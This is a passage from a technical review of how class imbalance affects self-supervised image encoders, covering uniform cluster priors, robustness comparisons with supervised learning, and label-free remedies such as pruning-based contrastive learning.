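With s = 1, the cosine is 0.50. Halving the strength of the automobile's own feature raises it to 0.63, which gives a harm ratio of 0.74. Even if that feature disappeared, the cosine would reach only 0.71, because the truck would keep its own feature. In this account, unlike in the block model, a rare class can move towards a similar one without merging with it.

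The attraction from trucks and the weakness of features found only in automobiles would both bring the classes closer, and they could operate together. Researchers could tell them apart by training an encoder with few automobiles and checking whether it still represents the features that only automobiles have. If it does, but places automobiles near trucks anyway, attraction would be the better explanation.

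### Frequency, variety and negatives

Both models attribute the shift entirely to how often something appears in training. Maity and colleagues let the number of images grow without limit, so even a class with a 1% share has unlimited distinct images. Liao and colleagues also assume plentiful samples. Neither theory can therefore show how much of the shift on CIFAR-10 comes from having only 50 different automobiles.

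A separate possible cause is the uniform cluster prior proposed by Assran and colleagues, a bias in the objective towards groups of equal size. Neither paper analyses it.

Both also assume a loss with negatives, so neither covers SimSiam, where rare classes also drifted towards similar ones. The attraction in the block model might still apply, because SimSiam also trains the encoder to match two views of an image, and a crop of a wheel is just as ambiguous there. But without the repulsion term, the objective in Theorem 3.2 would be lowest when every class shared the same point. SimSiam's stop-gradient prevents this, but the theorem does not include it.

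## Do the training objectives themselves favour groups of equal size?

Some training objectives clearly favour groups of equal size. SwAV divides each batch evenly among its clusters, and MSN's loss rises when clusters differ in size. For VICReg and SimCLR the preference is indirect, and the argument for it needs extra assumptions. Assran and colleagues argue that all four methods are variants of K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and so share its preference for clusters of equal size, called a uniform cluster prior.

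The block model attributes a rare class's shift to its small number of images. In this explanation, the objective itself discourages features that distinguish a small group. There is good evidence that the preference for groups of equal size exists, but much weaker evidence that it harms rare classes in particular.

### How K-means treats a small group

K-means divides points into K clusters so as to minimise the total squared distance between each point and the centre of its cluster:

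$$\min \sum_{k=1}^{K}\;\sum_{x\in X_k}\lVert x-\mu_k\rVert^2$$

where μ_k is the average of the points in cluster X_k. The formula does not mention cluster size. A preference for similar sizes arises because splitting off a small group removes little of the total. Separating two groups of n₁ and n₂ points, whose centres are a distance d apart, lowers the total by

$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1+n_2}\,d^2.$$

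With 1,000 points, the factor in front of d² is 250 for two equal groups and 9.9 for groups of 990 and 10.

Suppose an encoder records whether each of 1,000 photographs shows an automobile or a truck, and whether its background is light or dark. Automobiles and trucks are 4 units apart on one axis, and light and dark backgrounds are 2 units apart on the other. Half of the photographs of each vehicle type have a light background. The table gives the total squared distance remaining after dividing the photographs into two clusters.

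| Clusters | 500 automobiles, 500 trucks | 10 automobiles, 990 trucks |
|---|---|---|
| automobiles and trucks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| light and dark backgrounds | 4,000 | 158 |

When there are equal numbers of automobiles and trucks, K-means separates the photographs by vehicle. With only 10 automobiles, it separates them by background instead, putting half the trucks and five automobiles in each cluster. Automobiles are as far from trucks as before, but there are too few of them for the distance to matter. K-means switches to separating by background when automobiles make up less than about 6.7% of the photographs.

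K-means clusters points whose positions are fixed, whereas training an encoder changes those positions. If the training objective rewards clusters of equal size, the encoder can learn to ignore the differences between the vehicles and represent the backgrounds in more detail.

### Where the preference enters each objective

SwAV and MSN (Masked Siamese Networks) both learn K prototypes, which are vectors that act as cluster centres. The network gives each view of an image a list p of K probabilities, one for each prototype, and training makes the lists for two views of the same image agree. Assigning every image to the same prototype would achieve this trivially, so each method adds something to spread the images across the prototypes, and this addition introduces a preference for groups of equal size.

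SwAV adds a constraint. In a batch of N images, the assignments that serve as training targets must satisfy

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} p^{+}_{n,k} = \frac{N}{K}\quad\text{for every prototype } k.$$

The Sinkhorn-Knopp procedure approximately enforces equal group sizes by alternately rescaling the assignments of N images to K prototypes so that each prototype's total is N/K and each image's total is 1.

An average batch of 512 images from CIFAR-10-LT contains 206 airplanes and two trucks. With ten prototypes, each must receive 51.2 images' worth of assignments, so the airplanes must spread over at least five prototypes, while the trucks can fill only 4% of one and have to share it with other classes. Using more prototypes eases the conflict, because the constraint requires equal clusters but lets a common class occupy many of them and a rare class only a few. With about 248 prototypes, the 50 trucks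 among the dataset's 12,406 images could fill one of their own, and SwAV typically has thousands.

MSN adds an entropy term instead. Its loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H(p_n^{+},p_n)\;-\;\lambda\,H(\bar p)$$

where H(p⁺, p) is the cross-entropy between the assignments of two views, p̄ is the average assignment over the batch, and λ sets the strength of the preference. The entropy H(p̄) is highest when every prototype receives the same share. With two prototypes, it is 0.693 for an even split and 0.056 for a split of 99 to 1. The uneven split therefore costs 0.637λ more, so the encoder will choose it only if it makes the two views agree better by at least that much.

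VICReg, which has no prototypes, pulls two views of an image together and pushes the coordinates of the representation to be uncorrelated, each with a variance of about 1. Assran and colleagues prove that when the pull between views is weighted much more heavily than the other terms, the objective amounts to K-means with an extra term that keeps the cluster centres at right angles.

That proof is weaker evidence about classes, because it starts from groups made up of the views of a single image, and these groups are the same size whether or not the classes are. A feature that marks only 1% of images can also reach a variance of 1 if the encoder places those images about 10 units from the rest, instead of the 2 units needed for an even split. For SimCLR, the argument relies on an earlier result that SimCLR's loss is equivalent to VICReg's under certain conditions.

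### Batches with only a few classes

To test whether these objectives depend on balance, Assran and colleagues changed the composition of the mini-batches while training on ImageNet. In the normal condition, they drew 960 of the 1,000 classes for each batch and took the same number of images from each class. In the other, they drew only 8 classes per batch for SimCLR and 2 for the other methods, and took many more images from each.

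Every image remained equally likely to appear. With batches of 960 and a class of 1,300 images, the chance of drawing a particular image is

$$\frac{960}{1000}\times\frac{1}{1300} \;=\; \frac{2}{1000}\times\frac{480}{1300}.$$

They also tested two methods whose losses do not compare the images in a batch. MAE (masked autoencoder) hides three-quarters of an image and reconstructs the missing pixels. Data2vec uses a partly hidden image to predict a second network's representation of the full image.

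Each cell below gives the result with 960 classes per batch, followed by the result with few classes. The task in the last column involves estimating distances in computer-generated scenes.

| Method | Classes per batch | ImageNet, all labels | ImageNet, 1% of labels | CIFAR-100 | Distance task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 8 | 66.9 → 55.8 | – | 69.9 → 63.4 | 65.5 → 66.5 |
| VICReg | 2 | 69.1 → 51.4 | 48.6 → 18.1 | 69.7 → 60.8 | 69.0 → 69.8 |
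| MSN | 2 | 77.1 → 59.4 | 66.2 → 28.0 | 84.3 → 71.4 | 63.7 → 65.6 |
| data2vec | 2 | 41.5 → 40.6 | 27.4 → 31.4 | 50.3 → 48.6 | 49.7 → 48.2 |
| MAE | 2 | 65.9 → 65.8 | 35.1 → 34.8 | 75.0 → 75.4 | 72.4 → 71.7 |

In the paper's main table, SimCLR loses 11.2 points on ImageNet, VICReg and MSN each lose 17.7, data2vec loses 0.8 and MAE loses 0.1. The table's caption reverses the subtraction, giving it as normal batches minus few-class batches, which would make these losses gains. It is also unclear how many classes MSN's batches contained, because the appendix on training gives 10, while the main text and the table of MSN's results give 2.

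The three methods that spread representations across a batch lose a lot of accuracy at recognising objects, and even more when there are few labels. They lose nothing on the distance task, which depends less on what the objects are. This fits the K-means argument, because when a batch contains only two classes, grouping images by class gives only two large clusters. The objective therefore favours other features, such as pose or texture, that divide the images more finely.

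For SimCLR there is a simpler explanation. In a normal batch of 4,096, an image has about three others of its own class among the negatives. In a batch with eight classes it has 511, and the loss pushes the image away from all of them. That would damage the features for a class even if the loss did not favour equal clusters.

These experiments don't test rare classes, because no class in the dataset was rare and even the two-class batches contained equal numbers of examples from each. The results are also averages over all classes, so they cannot show whether performance fell more on some classes than on others.

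Experiments that change the dataset instead show smaller and less consistent drops in performance. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022) reports that MoCo v2, a contrastive method that keeps a long queue of negatives from past batches, scored only 0.71 points lower when trained on ImageNet-LT than on a balanced set of the same size. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* found a larger drop for SimCLR, from 20.82 to 13.65, using 115,846 ImageNet images in each set, though both scores are low for ImageNet.

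### Replacing the uniform prior

If the preference for equal clusters causes harm, a preference for unequal ones should help on long-tailed data. Assran and colleagues tested this with PMSN (Prior Matching for Siamese Networks), which replaces MSN's entropy term with

$$\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,q),\qquad q_k \propto \frac{1}{k^{\tau}}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL measures how far the average assignment p̄ is from a target distribution q. Here q is a power law with exponent τ, in which a few prototypes receive large shares and many receive small ones. Setting τ to 0 restores the uniform prior. The method needs no labels because it does not specify which images belong to the large clusters.

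The first test compared a uniform prior with a power-law prior on an artificial dataset, made by placing a handwritten digit in the corner of each CIFAR-10 photograph. The ten kinds of object were equally common, but the digit frequencies followed a power law with an exponent of 0.5, so the most common digit was only about 3.2 times as frequent as the rarest. The images nearest to each other in the representation had the same digit when the prior matched this power law, but different digits when it was uniform.

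The experiment illustrates well how an objective can discard a feature that divides the data unevenly when one that divides it evenly is available. But the weight on the prior was 100, compared with 1 in the ImageNet experiment, and the evidence is example images, with no accuracy figures.

The more realistic test used iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs with 8,142 classes and a natural long tail. The table gives linear-probe accuracy after pretraining on this dataset.

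| Prior | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 | Places205 (scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| uniform | 29.1 | 59.4 | 36.9 |
| power law, τ = 0.25 | 30.1 | 60.1 | 37.7 |
| true class frequencies | 32.1 | 60.3 | 38.3 |

The power law improves results by a point or less. With 8,142 prototypes and τ = 0.25, its largest share is only 9.5 times its smallest, whereas the dataset's imbalance ratio is 500. Using the true frequencies works better but requires knowing them.

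A wrong prior can do far more damage. After pretraining on ImageNet, whose classes are nearly equal in size, the same power-law prior cut accuracy on iNaturalist from 41.9% to 22.0% and on CIFAR-100 from 81.7% to 63.8%. Using this prior without knowing how imbalanced a collection is therefore risks a large loss of accuracy for a small gain.

### A second comparison on iNaturalist

Assran and colleagues report no separate results for rare species. Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues (2024) do report them in *On Partial Prototype Collapse in the DINO Family of Self-Supervised Methods*, and their comparison favours the uniform prior. They trained MSN and PMSN on iNaturalist at three values of the strength λ.

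| Prior | λ | Many | Medium | Few | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| uniform (MSN) | 1 | 51.4 | 43.9 | 41.8 | 43.8 |
| uniform (MSN) | 5 | 49.6 | 42.5 | 40.4 | 42.3 |
| uniform (MSN) | 15 | 49.5 | 40.6 | 39.1 | 40.9 |
| power law (PMSN) | 1 | 48.9 | 41.3 | 39.7 | 41.4 |
| power law (PMSN) | 5 | 50.2 | 41.9 | 39.7 | 41.8 |
| power law (PMSN) | 15 | 49.1 | 41.4 | 38.7 | 41.0 |

The uniform prior does better on rare species at every strength. Strengthening it lowers accuracy, as the K-means argument predicts, but on common species as well as rare ones. Raising λ from 1 to 15 lowers accuracy by 2.7 points in the Few group and 1.9 points in the Many group.

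With λ = 5 and the same network size in both experiments, MSN reached 42.3% in this one and 29.1% in the earlier one. Other training settings evidently matter much more than the choice of prior, which makes a difference of 1 to 3 points. PMSN did score slightly higher, 64.2% to 63.5%, when Govindarajan and colleagues used labels to update the whole network.

They also found that these methods can satisfy a uniform prior without forming equal clusters, because several prototypes can converge to almost the same vector and share one large cluster. Suppose 80% of images belong to one group and 20% to another. If eight of ten prototypes sit at the centre of the large group and two at the centre of the small one, each prototype gets exactly 10% of the images and the small group stays intact.

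Duplicate prototypes are common. In one version of DINO, a widely used method, only 1,078 of the 65,536 prototypes were distinct, and those with the most copies tended to receive the most images. A uniform prior on prototypes therefore favours groups of equal size much less than it appears to.

The results in *Why Prototypes Collapse* (Arteaga, Aasan and colleagues, 2025) do not support a simple rule that more even clusters mean worse features for rare classes. Under that rule, preventing duplicate clusters should hurt rare classes further, because the equal shares then apply to distinct clusters. On iNaturalist, adding a term that pushes prototypes apart raised DINO's accuracy by 4.6 points on the Many group and 3.1 points on the Few group, but it slightly lowered accuracy in all groups for CARP, a similar method. Finer clusters may help because they leave room for a rare species to have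 its own cluster.

### Do newer methods avoid the problem?

Recent self-distillation methods, in which a student network learns to match a slowly changing teacher, mostly keep the equal-size step. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) notes that DINOv2 replaced centering, DINO's method of spreading images over prototypes, with SwAV's Sinkhorn-Knopp procedure. *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (2026) still describes DINOv2-style training with balanced assignments. Returning to centering would not remove the preference for equal-size groups, since Govindarajan and colleagues show that one form of it is equivalent to a single round of Sinkhorn-Knopp that uses a running average instead of the batch average.

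*DINOv3* (2025) also changed the data, grouping web images into clusters and drawing a balanced sample across the clusters before training.

Some evidence suggests that DINO needs help with imbalanced data. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) reports that DINO did worse on 11 of 12 other datasets when trained on LAIONet, a very imbalanced collection of web images, than when trained on ImageNet. Using a random quarter of the prototypes at each step closed much of the gap. But LAIONet and ImageNet differ in more than class balance, so imbalance may not explain the whole gap.

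Reconstruction has no step that favours groups of equal size, so there is none to remove. Its performance has also caught up. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025) describes Pixio, an updated MAE trained on 2 billion web images, which matches or exceeds DINOv3. Pixio's developers also filtered their images, so its results do not show that reconstruction can handle whatever imbalance unfiltered web images contain.

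Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested this more directly in *Learning Imbalanced Data with Vision Transformers*. They report that features learned by reconstruction on ImageNet-LT transferred to other datasets about as well as features learned from a balanced set of similar size. When they followed the full MAE recipe, which then trains the network with labels, accuracy was 69.2% on the balanced set but 54.5% on ImageNet-LT. The labels in that last stage were also long-tailed, so the 14.7-point loss cannot be attributed to reconstruction.

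A rare class might still suffer without a uniform prior. MAE's loss is an average over images, so a class with few images contributes little to it. Like MAE, SimSiam has no explicit term that spreads images over clusters, yet Maity and colleagues found that rare classes drifted towards similar ones under it. Repeating their experiment with MAE would help to separate the effect of the prior from that of rarity.

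*LeJEPA* (2025) specifies the overall shape of the representations by adding a term, SIGReg, that pushes them towards a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction. This target has no clusters, so it does not require clusters of equal size, but it also leaves no obvious place for a small, well-separated class. Das and Chaudhari (2026) found in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that the features do not reach this target in practice, so it is unclear how strictly it applies.

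*Dataset-Level Regularization for Joint-Embedding Self-Supervised Learning* tests SIGReg and SimCLR on medical images, with some classes reduced to fewer examples. Its method computes the spreading term from the whole dataset periodically, instead of from each batch. Linear-probe recall on the rare classes rose by 8.6 points for SIGReg and 10.3 for SimCLR, so part of the harm came from batches that represent the data poorly.

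The rest of the problem is how much weight each class has. For a SIGReg-type term, the paper compares the gradient (the direction in which training moves a representation) with the gradient that would result if every class counted equally. For images of rare classes, the two gradients differed more as those classes shrank, even when they were calculated from every image in the dataset.

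## Does self-supervised learning treat rare classes better than supervised learning?

On large collections of photographs, imbalance in the pretraining data usually lowers a self-supervised encoder's accuracy less than a supervised encoder's. On ImageNet-LT, this is true for accuracy on rare classes as well as average accuracy. But a supervised encoder can lose more accuracy to imbalance and still recognise rare classes better. In the most careful study of small medical datasets, supervised learning was usually both more accurate and more robust to imbalance.

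### Self-supervision as a first stage

In an early case for self-supervision, Yang and Xu (2020) argued in *Rethinking the Value of Labels for Improving Class-Imbalanced Learning* that imbalanced labels bias a classifier towards common classes, and that training first without labels gives it a less biased start. They trained networks on long-tailed data without labels, then on the same images with labels. Compared with ordinary supervised training, this cut the error rate from 61.6% to 54.4% on ImageNet-LT and from 39.3% to 35.6% on iNaturalist. Accuracy improved most on rare classes and did not fall on common ones.

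The gain from self-supervised pre-training depends on how well the supervised method already handles imbalance. On CIFAR-10-LT with an imbalance ratio of 100, pre-training cut the error of a class-weighted loss from 27.63% to 23.47%, but cut that of LDAM-DRW, a stronger method that enforces a wider margin around rare classes, only from 22.97% to 22.17%. On ImageNet-LT, however, a strong supervised method still gained 4 points.

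*Simplifying Neural Network Training Under Class Imbalance* (2023) also reports an advantage for self-supervision. Encoders pretrained on ImageNet without labels did better than encoders pretrained with labels, once both were fine-tuned on imbalanced data. Neither this paper nor the previous one isolates how imbalance affects the encoder, since the previous one used long-tailed labels in the final stage and this one used nearly balanced pretraining data.

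### How much accuracy each kind of encoder loses

Liu and colleagues isolated the effect of class imbalance by pretraining encoders with and without labels, on long-tailed data and on balanced data of the same size. They then compared how much performance each kind of pretraining lost to the imbalance. The self-supervised methods were MoCo v2 and SimSiam. The long-tailed datasets were CIFAR-10 with imbalance ratios of 10 and 100, ImageNet-LT, and a more imbalanced version of ImageNet with a ratio of about 400. They also shrank each dataset in steps to an eighth of its size.

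They measured robustness by the relative gap,

$$\Delta(n,r) = \frac{A(n,1)-A(n,r)}{A(n,1)},$$

where A(n, 1) is the accuracy after pretraining on n balanced images and A(n, r) is the accuracy after pretraining on n imbalanced ones. A fall from 50% to 45% gives a gap of 10%.

In-domain accuracy was measured with a linear probe on ImageNet. Out-of-domain accuracy is the average after fine-tuning the whole network on each of four other datasets, which cover bird species, car models, aircraft and pets. Each cell in the table below gives accuracy after balanced pretraining, then after pretraining on ImageNet-LT or a smaller sample of it, with the relative gap in brackets.

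| Pretraining images | MoCo v2, in domain | Supervised, in domain | MoCo v2, out of domain | Supervised, out of domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116,000 | 50.4 → 49.5 (1.8%) | 54.3 → 52.9 (2.6%) | 80.3 → 80.2 (0.1%) | 76.6 → 75.5 (1.4%) |
| 87,000 | 43.5 → 43.2 (0.7%) | 51.6 → 49.6 (3.9%) | 79.8 → 80.1 (−0.4%) | 74.7 → 73.3 (1.9%) |
| 58,000 | 40.9 → 39.5 (3.4%) | 46.1 → 44.0 (4.6%) | 79.7 → 79.5 (0.3%) | 71.9 → 70.4 (2.1%) |
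| 29,000 | 37.0 → 36.6 (1.1%) | 40.5 → 37.3 (7.9%) | 77.4 → 77.8 (−0.5%) | 67.4 → 65.8 (2.4%) |
| 14,000 | 30.8 → 30.5 (1.0%) | 26.3 → 24.9 (5.3%) | 77.0 → 77.3 (−0.4%) | 59.1 → 57.8 (2.2%) |

MoCo v2 has a smaller gap than supervised learning in all ten comparisons. SimSiam's out-of-domain gap never exceeds 0.6%, and a test on object detection gave the same ordering. The direction of the result is therefore convincing, but its size is less certain. With 116,000 images, the in-domain losses are 0.9 and 1.4 points, and Liu and colleagues report no spread for these losses. Their error bars elsewhere cover repeated evaluations of an encoder, not repeated pretraining.

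The published results include no balanced set of 80,000 images, the size of the harsher version. Interpolating between the balanced results at 58,000 and 87,000 images suggests in-domain gaps of about 5% for MoCo v2 and 8% for supervised learning. MoCo v2 would still be more robust, but its gap would be larger than any in the table.

A method can have a small gap and still have low accuracy. In domain, the supervised encoder trained on long-tailed data scored higher than MoCo v2 trained on balanced data with 29,000 images or more, and MoCo v2 scored higher only with 14,000. Out of domain, MoCo v2 scored higher at every dataset size, by almost 20 points at the smallest.

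Results for self-supervised methods vary widely between studies. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues found that SimSiam's accuracy fell from 82.0% with balanced data to 81.4% with an imbalance ratio of 100. For SimCLR at the same ratio and dataset size, Jiang and colleagues found a loss of 5.3 points, and Hoang and colleagues found a loss of 9.3. A supervised encoder that lost 3 points would therefore seem less robust to imbalance than SimSiam in the first study, but more robust than SimCLR in the other two.

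### How common classes could help rare ones

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the features that each kind of training rewards. A supervised loss rewards only features that help distinguish the labelled classes, and the common classes dominate that loss. Self-supervised training also picks up features that vary within the common classes, and some of these may happen to identify a rare class.

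They prove this for a simplified problem with two common classes and one rare one. Each input is a vector with d coordinates, and e₁ and e₂ are two perpendicular directions:

$$x=\begin{cases} \phantom{-}e_1-q\tau e_2+\rho\xi & \text{(common class 1)}\\ -e_1-q\tau e_2+\rho\xi & \text{(common class 2)}\\ \phantom{-}e_2+\rho\xi & \text{(rare class)}\end{cases}$$

Here q is 0 or 1 with equal probability, ξ is random noise, τ = d^(1/5) and ρ = d^(−1/5). The direction e₁ separates the common classes, and e₂ identifies the rare class. The common classes also vary along e₂, but that variation does not help separate them.

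The self-supervised model is a matrix W that minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[(W(x+\xi))^{\top}(W(x+\xi'))\big]+\tfrac12\lVert W^{\top}W\rVert_F^2,$$

where ξ and ξ′ are independent noise that creates two views of x. The solution keeps the directions in which the data have the largest average squared value. With d = 100,000, τ is 10 and ρ is 0.1. The average squared value is then about 50 along e₂, because half of the common examples lie at −10, compared with about 1 along e₁ and 0.01 along any other direction. The model therefore learns e₂ from the common classes alone.

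Supervised training finds the smallest weights that separate all the training examples by a fixed margin. The model could use e₂ to recognise the rare class, with a weight vector of length 1. But the theorem allows at most d^(1/5) rare examples, which is ten when d is 100,000, and a smaller vector can recognise so few. In 100,000 dimensions the noise in different examples points in almost perpendicular directions, so a vector built from the noise in those ten can pick them out with a squared length of only about 0.01. The smallest solution therefore memorises the noise, which is useless for recognising new examples of the rare class.

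Theorem 3.1 gives bounds that hold with high probability. The supervised features' total squared weight on e₂ is at most of order d^(−1/10), while the part of e₂ that the self-supervised features capture has length at least 1 minus a term of order d^(−1/5). These bounds describe behavior in very high dimensions, since d^(−1/10) is still 0.32 at d = 100,000.

The result depends on the common classes varying strongly along e₂. If τ were 0, only the ten rare examples would contain that feature, and self-supervised training would hardly favor it over noise. The theorem thus explains how a rare class can benefit from features it shares with common classes, but it does not guarantee that the model will learn a feature that only the rare class has.

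### A test with half-images

Liu and colleagues tested the explanation on modified CIFAR-10 images. They made five classes common, with 5,000 images each, and five rare, with 10 each. In a common-class image, the left half showed the labelled object and the right half came from a random CIFAR-10 image. In a rare-class image, the left half was blank and the right half showed the object. After pretraining, they trained a linear classifier on 25,000 labelled images of the five rare classes.

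SimCLR's features gave 70.1% accuracy on the rare classes, and supervised features gave 44.3%. A supervised network trained only on the 50 rare images reached 36.5%, about the same as a network with random weights.

This is the only accuracy on rare classes that their paper reports, and it overstates how much self-supervision could help a truly scarce class. If the random right halves came from all ten original classes, as the description suggests, about 2,500 of them showed each supposedly rare kind of object. Using those halves would not have helped the supervised network predict its labels, but SimCLR could still learn from them. The experiment is good evidence that labels can make a network ignore useful content, but it does not test how either method performs when that content is almost absent.

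### Results for rare classes on ImageNet-LT

An average gap cannot show whether each rare class kept its accuracy, and Liu and colleagues give no per-class results for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, even in their appendices. The out-of-domain average is even weaker evidence about the rare classes, because it measures accuracy on other datasets with their own classes.

*Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* fills part of this gap by comparing MoCo v2 with supervised learning on ImageNet-LT and on a balanced set of the same size. It reports accuracy by class frequency. Each cell gives the accuracy after balanced pretraining, then after long-tailed pretraining.

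| Encoder | Many | Medium | Few | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 33.84 → 33.36 | 31.66 → 31.45 | 30.63 → 30.99 | 32.36 → 32.13 |
| Supervised | 47.52 → 48.05 | 45.88 → 43.48 | 44.85 → 40.99 | 46.37 → 44.90 |

MoCo v2's average accuracy fell by 0.23 percentage points (the paper reports the relative drop, 0.71%). Its accuracy on rare classes (Few) rose by the equivalent of about ten images in a validation set of 20,000, which is best treated as no change. The supervised encoder lost 3.86 points on Few and gained half a point on common classes (Many), which widened its accuracy gap between the two from 2.7 to 7.1 points.

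This is the best evidence that self-supervised learning can avoid a loss of accuracy on rare classes that supervised learning causes. But the supervised encoder was still 10 points more accurate on Few after that loss. The paper warns that relative drops become unreliable when the starting accuracies differ a lot, and here they differ by 14 points. An encoder may also lose less accuracy because it learned less about every class in the first place.

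ImageNet-LT is also the dataset most favourable to self-supervised learning. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the Few classes lost only 0.05 points there with all the labels, but 6.1 points on CIFAR-10. These studies don't include supervised results by class on CIFAR-10, so it is unclear whether the advantage on rare classes extends to that dataset. *On Representation Learning Under Class Imbalance* calls self-supervised pretraining "insensitive to imbalance" in its abstract, which is too strong for the CIFAR results.

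### What the balanced probe leaves out

Liu and colleagues trained their in-domain probe on labels for the full ImageNet training set. Jiang and colleagues' few-shot results showed that plentiful labels can hide much of the damage to a self-supervised encoder. Plentiful labels could also hide damage to a supervised encoder, so it is unclear which method would do better with a probe trained on fewer labels.

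The balanced probe also removes a known weakness of supervised learning, because it discards the supervised network's own classifier, which imbalance harms more than the encoder. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the labels long-tailed. Plain supervised training scored 49.3% on ImageNet-LT, and retraining its classifier with rare classes sampled more often raised this to 52.0%. MoCo v2 followed by supervised fine-tuning and the same kind of retraining reached 55.0%. Self-supervised pretraining therefore helped here as well, but RIDE, a more complicated supervised method that uses the labels to correct for imbalance, scored about the same, at 54.9%.

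### Small medical datasets

Medical images are a harder test, because the datasets are often small and the rare class is often the one that matters. *Comparative analysis of supervised and self-supervised learning* (Espis, Marzi and Diciotti, 2025) compared supervised learning with VICReg on four two-class tasks. Three had small training sets: predicting age group from brain scans (843 images on average), and diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans (771) and pneumonia from chest X-rays (1,214). The fourth used 33,484 retinal scans, and the comparison on that task also included the reconstruction method MAE.

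The experiments varied one class's share of the training set from 10% to 90%, so the imbalance ratio was at most 9. They also varied how many images had labels, and the small experiments were repeated 30 times. The supervised network and VICReg had the same architecture and augmentations.

Supervised learning generally did better on the small datasets, even when only 5% or 10% of the images had labels. It was also more robust to imbalance in most settings, except on the Alzheimer's data. Self-supervised learning, which is meant for cases with many images and few labels, was clearly better only on the large retinal dataset when 1% of the images had labels.

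Several features of the design may explain why these results differ from those on ImageNet. Espis and colleagues used imbalanced labels in both stages and gave the supervised network a loss that weights the rare class more heavily. VICReg can't make this correction during pretraining because it uses no labels. They took most training settings from earlier work instead of tuning them, and VICReg's results varied considerably between runs. They also pretrained on the same small dataset they used for the task, so a hospital with a large archive of unlabelled scans might get better results from self-supervision.

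The choice of VICReg may matter too. Sharma and colleagues found that the accuracy of eight existing self-supervised methods on RetinaMNIST ranged from 41.2% to 52.5%, though they included no supervised baseline. VICReg had the highest accuracy of all on their pneumonia data, so a poor choice of method is less likely to explain the result on that task.

The results in this comparison are areas under curves, mainly the ROC-AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random person without it. ROC-AUC treats the two classes symmetrically and does not show how many rare-class cases a classifier would miss. Zhang, Zheng and Gu (2022) do report errors by class in *Dive into the Details of Self-Supervised Learning for Medical Image Analysis*. They pretrained networks on lung scans without labels, then fine-tuned them to separate true nodules, the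 rare class, from false alarms, at imbalance ratios from about 7 to 40. The baseline was the same network, initialized with random weights and trained with labels.

Pretraining changed accuracy on the common class by less than half a point. On the rare class, it helped when the labels were moderately imbalanced, had little effect when they were relatively balanced, and could hurt when they were extremely imbalanced. Zhang and colleagues suggest that imbalanced pretraining skews the representations towards the common class, and that fine-tuning corrects this only if the labelled data contain enough rare examples.

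They also offer a simple reason why better features should help the rare class most. Suppose the two classes form bell curves of equal width, and λ is the size of the rare class divided by that of the common one. For the best possible classifier, the error rates satisfy

$$\epsilon_{\text{rare}}\le\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\,e^{-D},\qquad \epsilon_{\text{common}}\le\sqrt{\lambda}\,e^{-D},$$

where D grows with the separation between the classes. If λ is 0.1, raising D from 2 to 3 lowers the limit on the rare class's error from 43% to 16%, and the limit on the common class's error only from 4.3% to 1.6%. But the argument assumes that self-supervision increases the separation. If rarity draws the two classes together in the representation, as Maity and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, the same formula makes the rare class suffer most.

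Not every small study favours supervised learning. *Self-Supervised Learning Featuring Small-Scale Image Dataset for Treatable Retinal Diseases Classification* (2024) reports that self-supervised models did better than transfer learning, which adapts a pretrained network, on imbalanced sets of 125 to 4,000 retinal scans. On the two smaller sets, though, the best model of each kind did worst on the same class, drusen (deposits under the retina). The survey *Data Balancing Strategies* (2025) lists the conflict between Liu and colleagues' findings and those of Espis and colleagues as an open question. The medical studies differ in labels, methods and baselines as well as dataset size, so they cannot show how much data self-supervised learning needs before it becomes robust to class imbalance.

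### More robust, and still harmful

If imbalance lowers performance on a rare class by 10 points under supervised learning and by 4 under self-supervised learning, self-supervised learning is more robust to imbalance, but it still performs worse on that class than it would with balanced data.

Liu and colleagues' relative gap also uses average accuracy. It is −0.9% for Jiang and colleagues' SimCLR encoders on CIFAR-100, probed with all the labels, which would count as better than perfect robustness to class imbalance. The same formula gives a loss of 6.4% when applied only to the rare classes.

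The robustness and the harm may have a common cause. In the toy example, a self-supervised encoder represents the rare class through features it learned from common ones. If automobiles are rare, an encoder that relies on features they share with trucks could keep some accuracy on automobiles but place the two classes closer together. To check this, researchers could cut the automobile class to 50 images, train a supervised and a self-supervised encoder on the same data, and compare their accuracy on automobiles and the distance each puts between automobiles and trucks.

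## Can the damage be repaired without class labels?

Methods that don't use class labels can repair part of the damage. Several raise accuracy on rare classes, but most also raise it on common classes, so the gap often stays the same or grows. When Maity and colleagues tested one such method on CIFAR-10, most of the shift towards a similar class remained.

The obvious remedy is to show the encoder rare images more often or weight them more heavily in training, but without labels a method must first estimate which images are rare, usually from the encoder's behavior on them.

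| Remedy | Sign that an image is rare | What the method does |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning | its representation changes when the smallest weights are removed | raises its loss |
| Density estimate | few other representations lie near it | regularises the encoder more strongly for it |
| Loss history | its loss stays high for many epochs | alters it more heavily |
| Temperature schedule | none | alternates between learning groups and learning individual images |
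| Outside images | its loss is high, but it resembles the dataset | adds it to the training data |
| Clustering | it belongs to a small cluster | draws more evenly from the clusters |

### Pruning during training

To prune a network is to set its smallest weights to zero. Jiang and colleagues drew on an earlier finding that pruning a trained classifier does most harm to rare and difficult images. Their method, SDCLR (self-damaging contrastive learning), prunes the encoder while it is still learning:

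1. At the start of each epoch, or pass through the training images, mark the encoder's smallest weights: 90% of them for CIFAR and 30% for ImageNet.
2. Make two altered views of each image in the batch, as in SimCLR.
3. Pass one view through the full encoder and the other through a copy in which the marked weights are zero. Each copy has its own batch normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's outputs, because the two produce outputs with different statistics.
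4. Pass both results through the projection head and compute SimCLR's loss.
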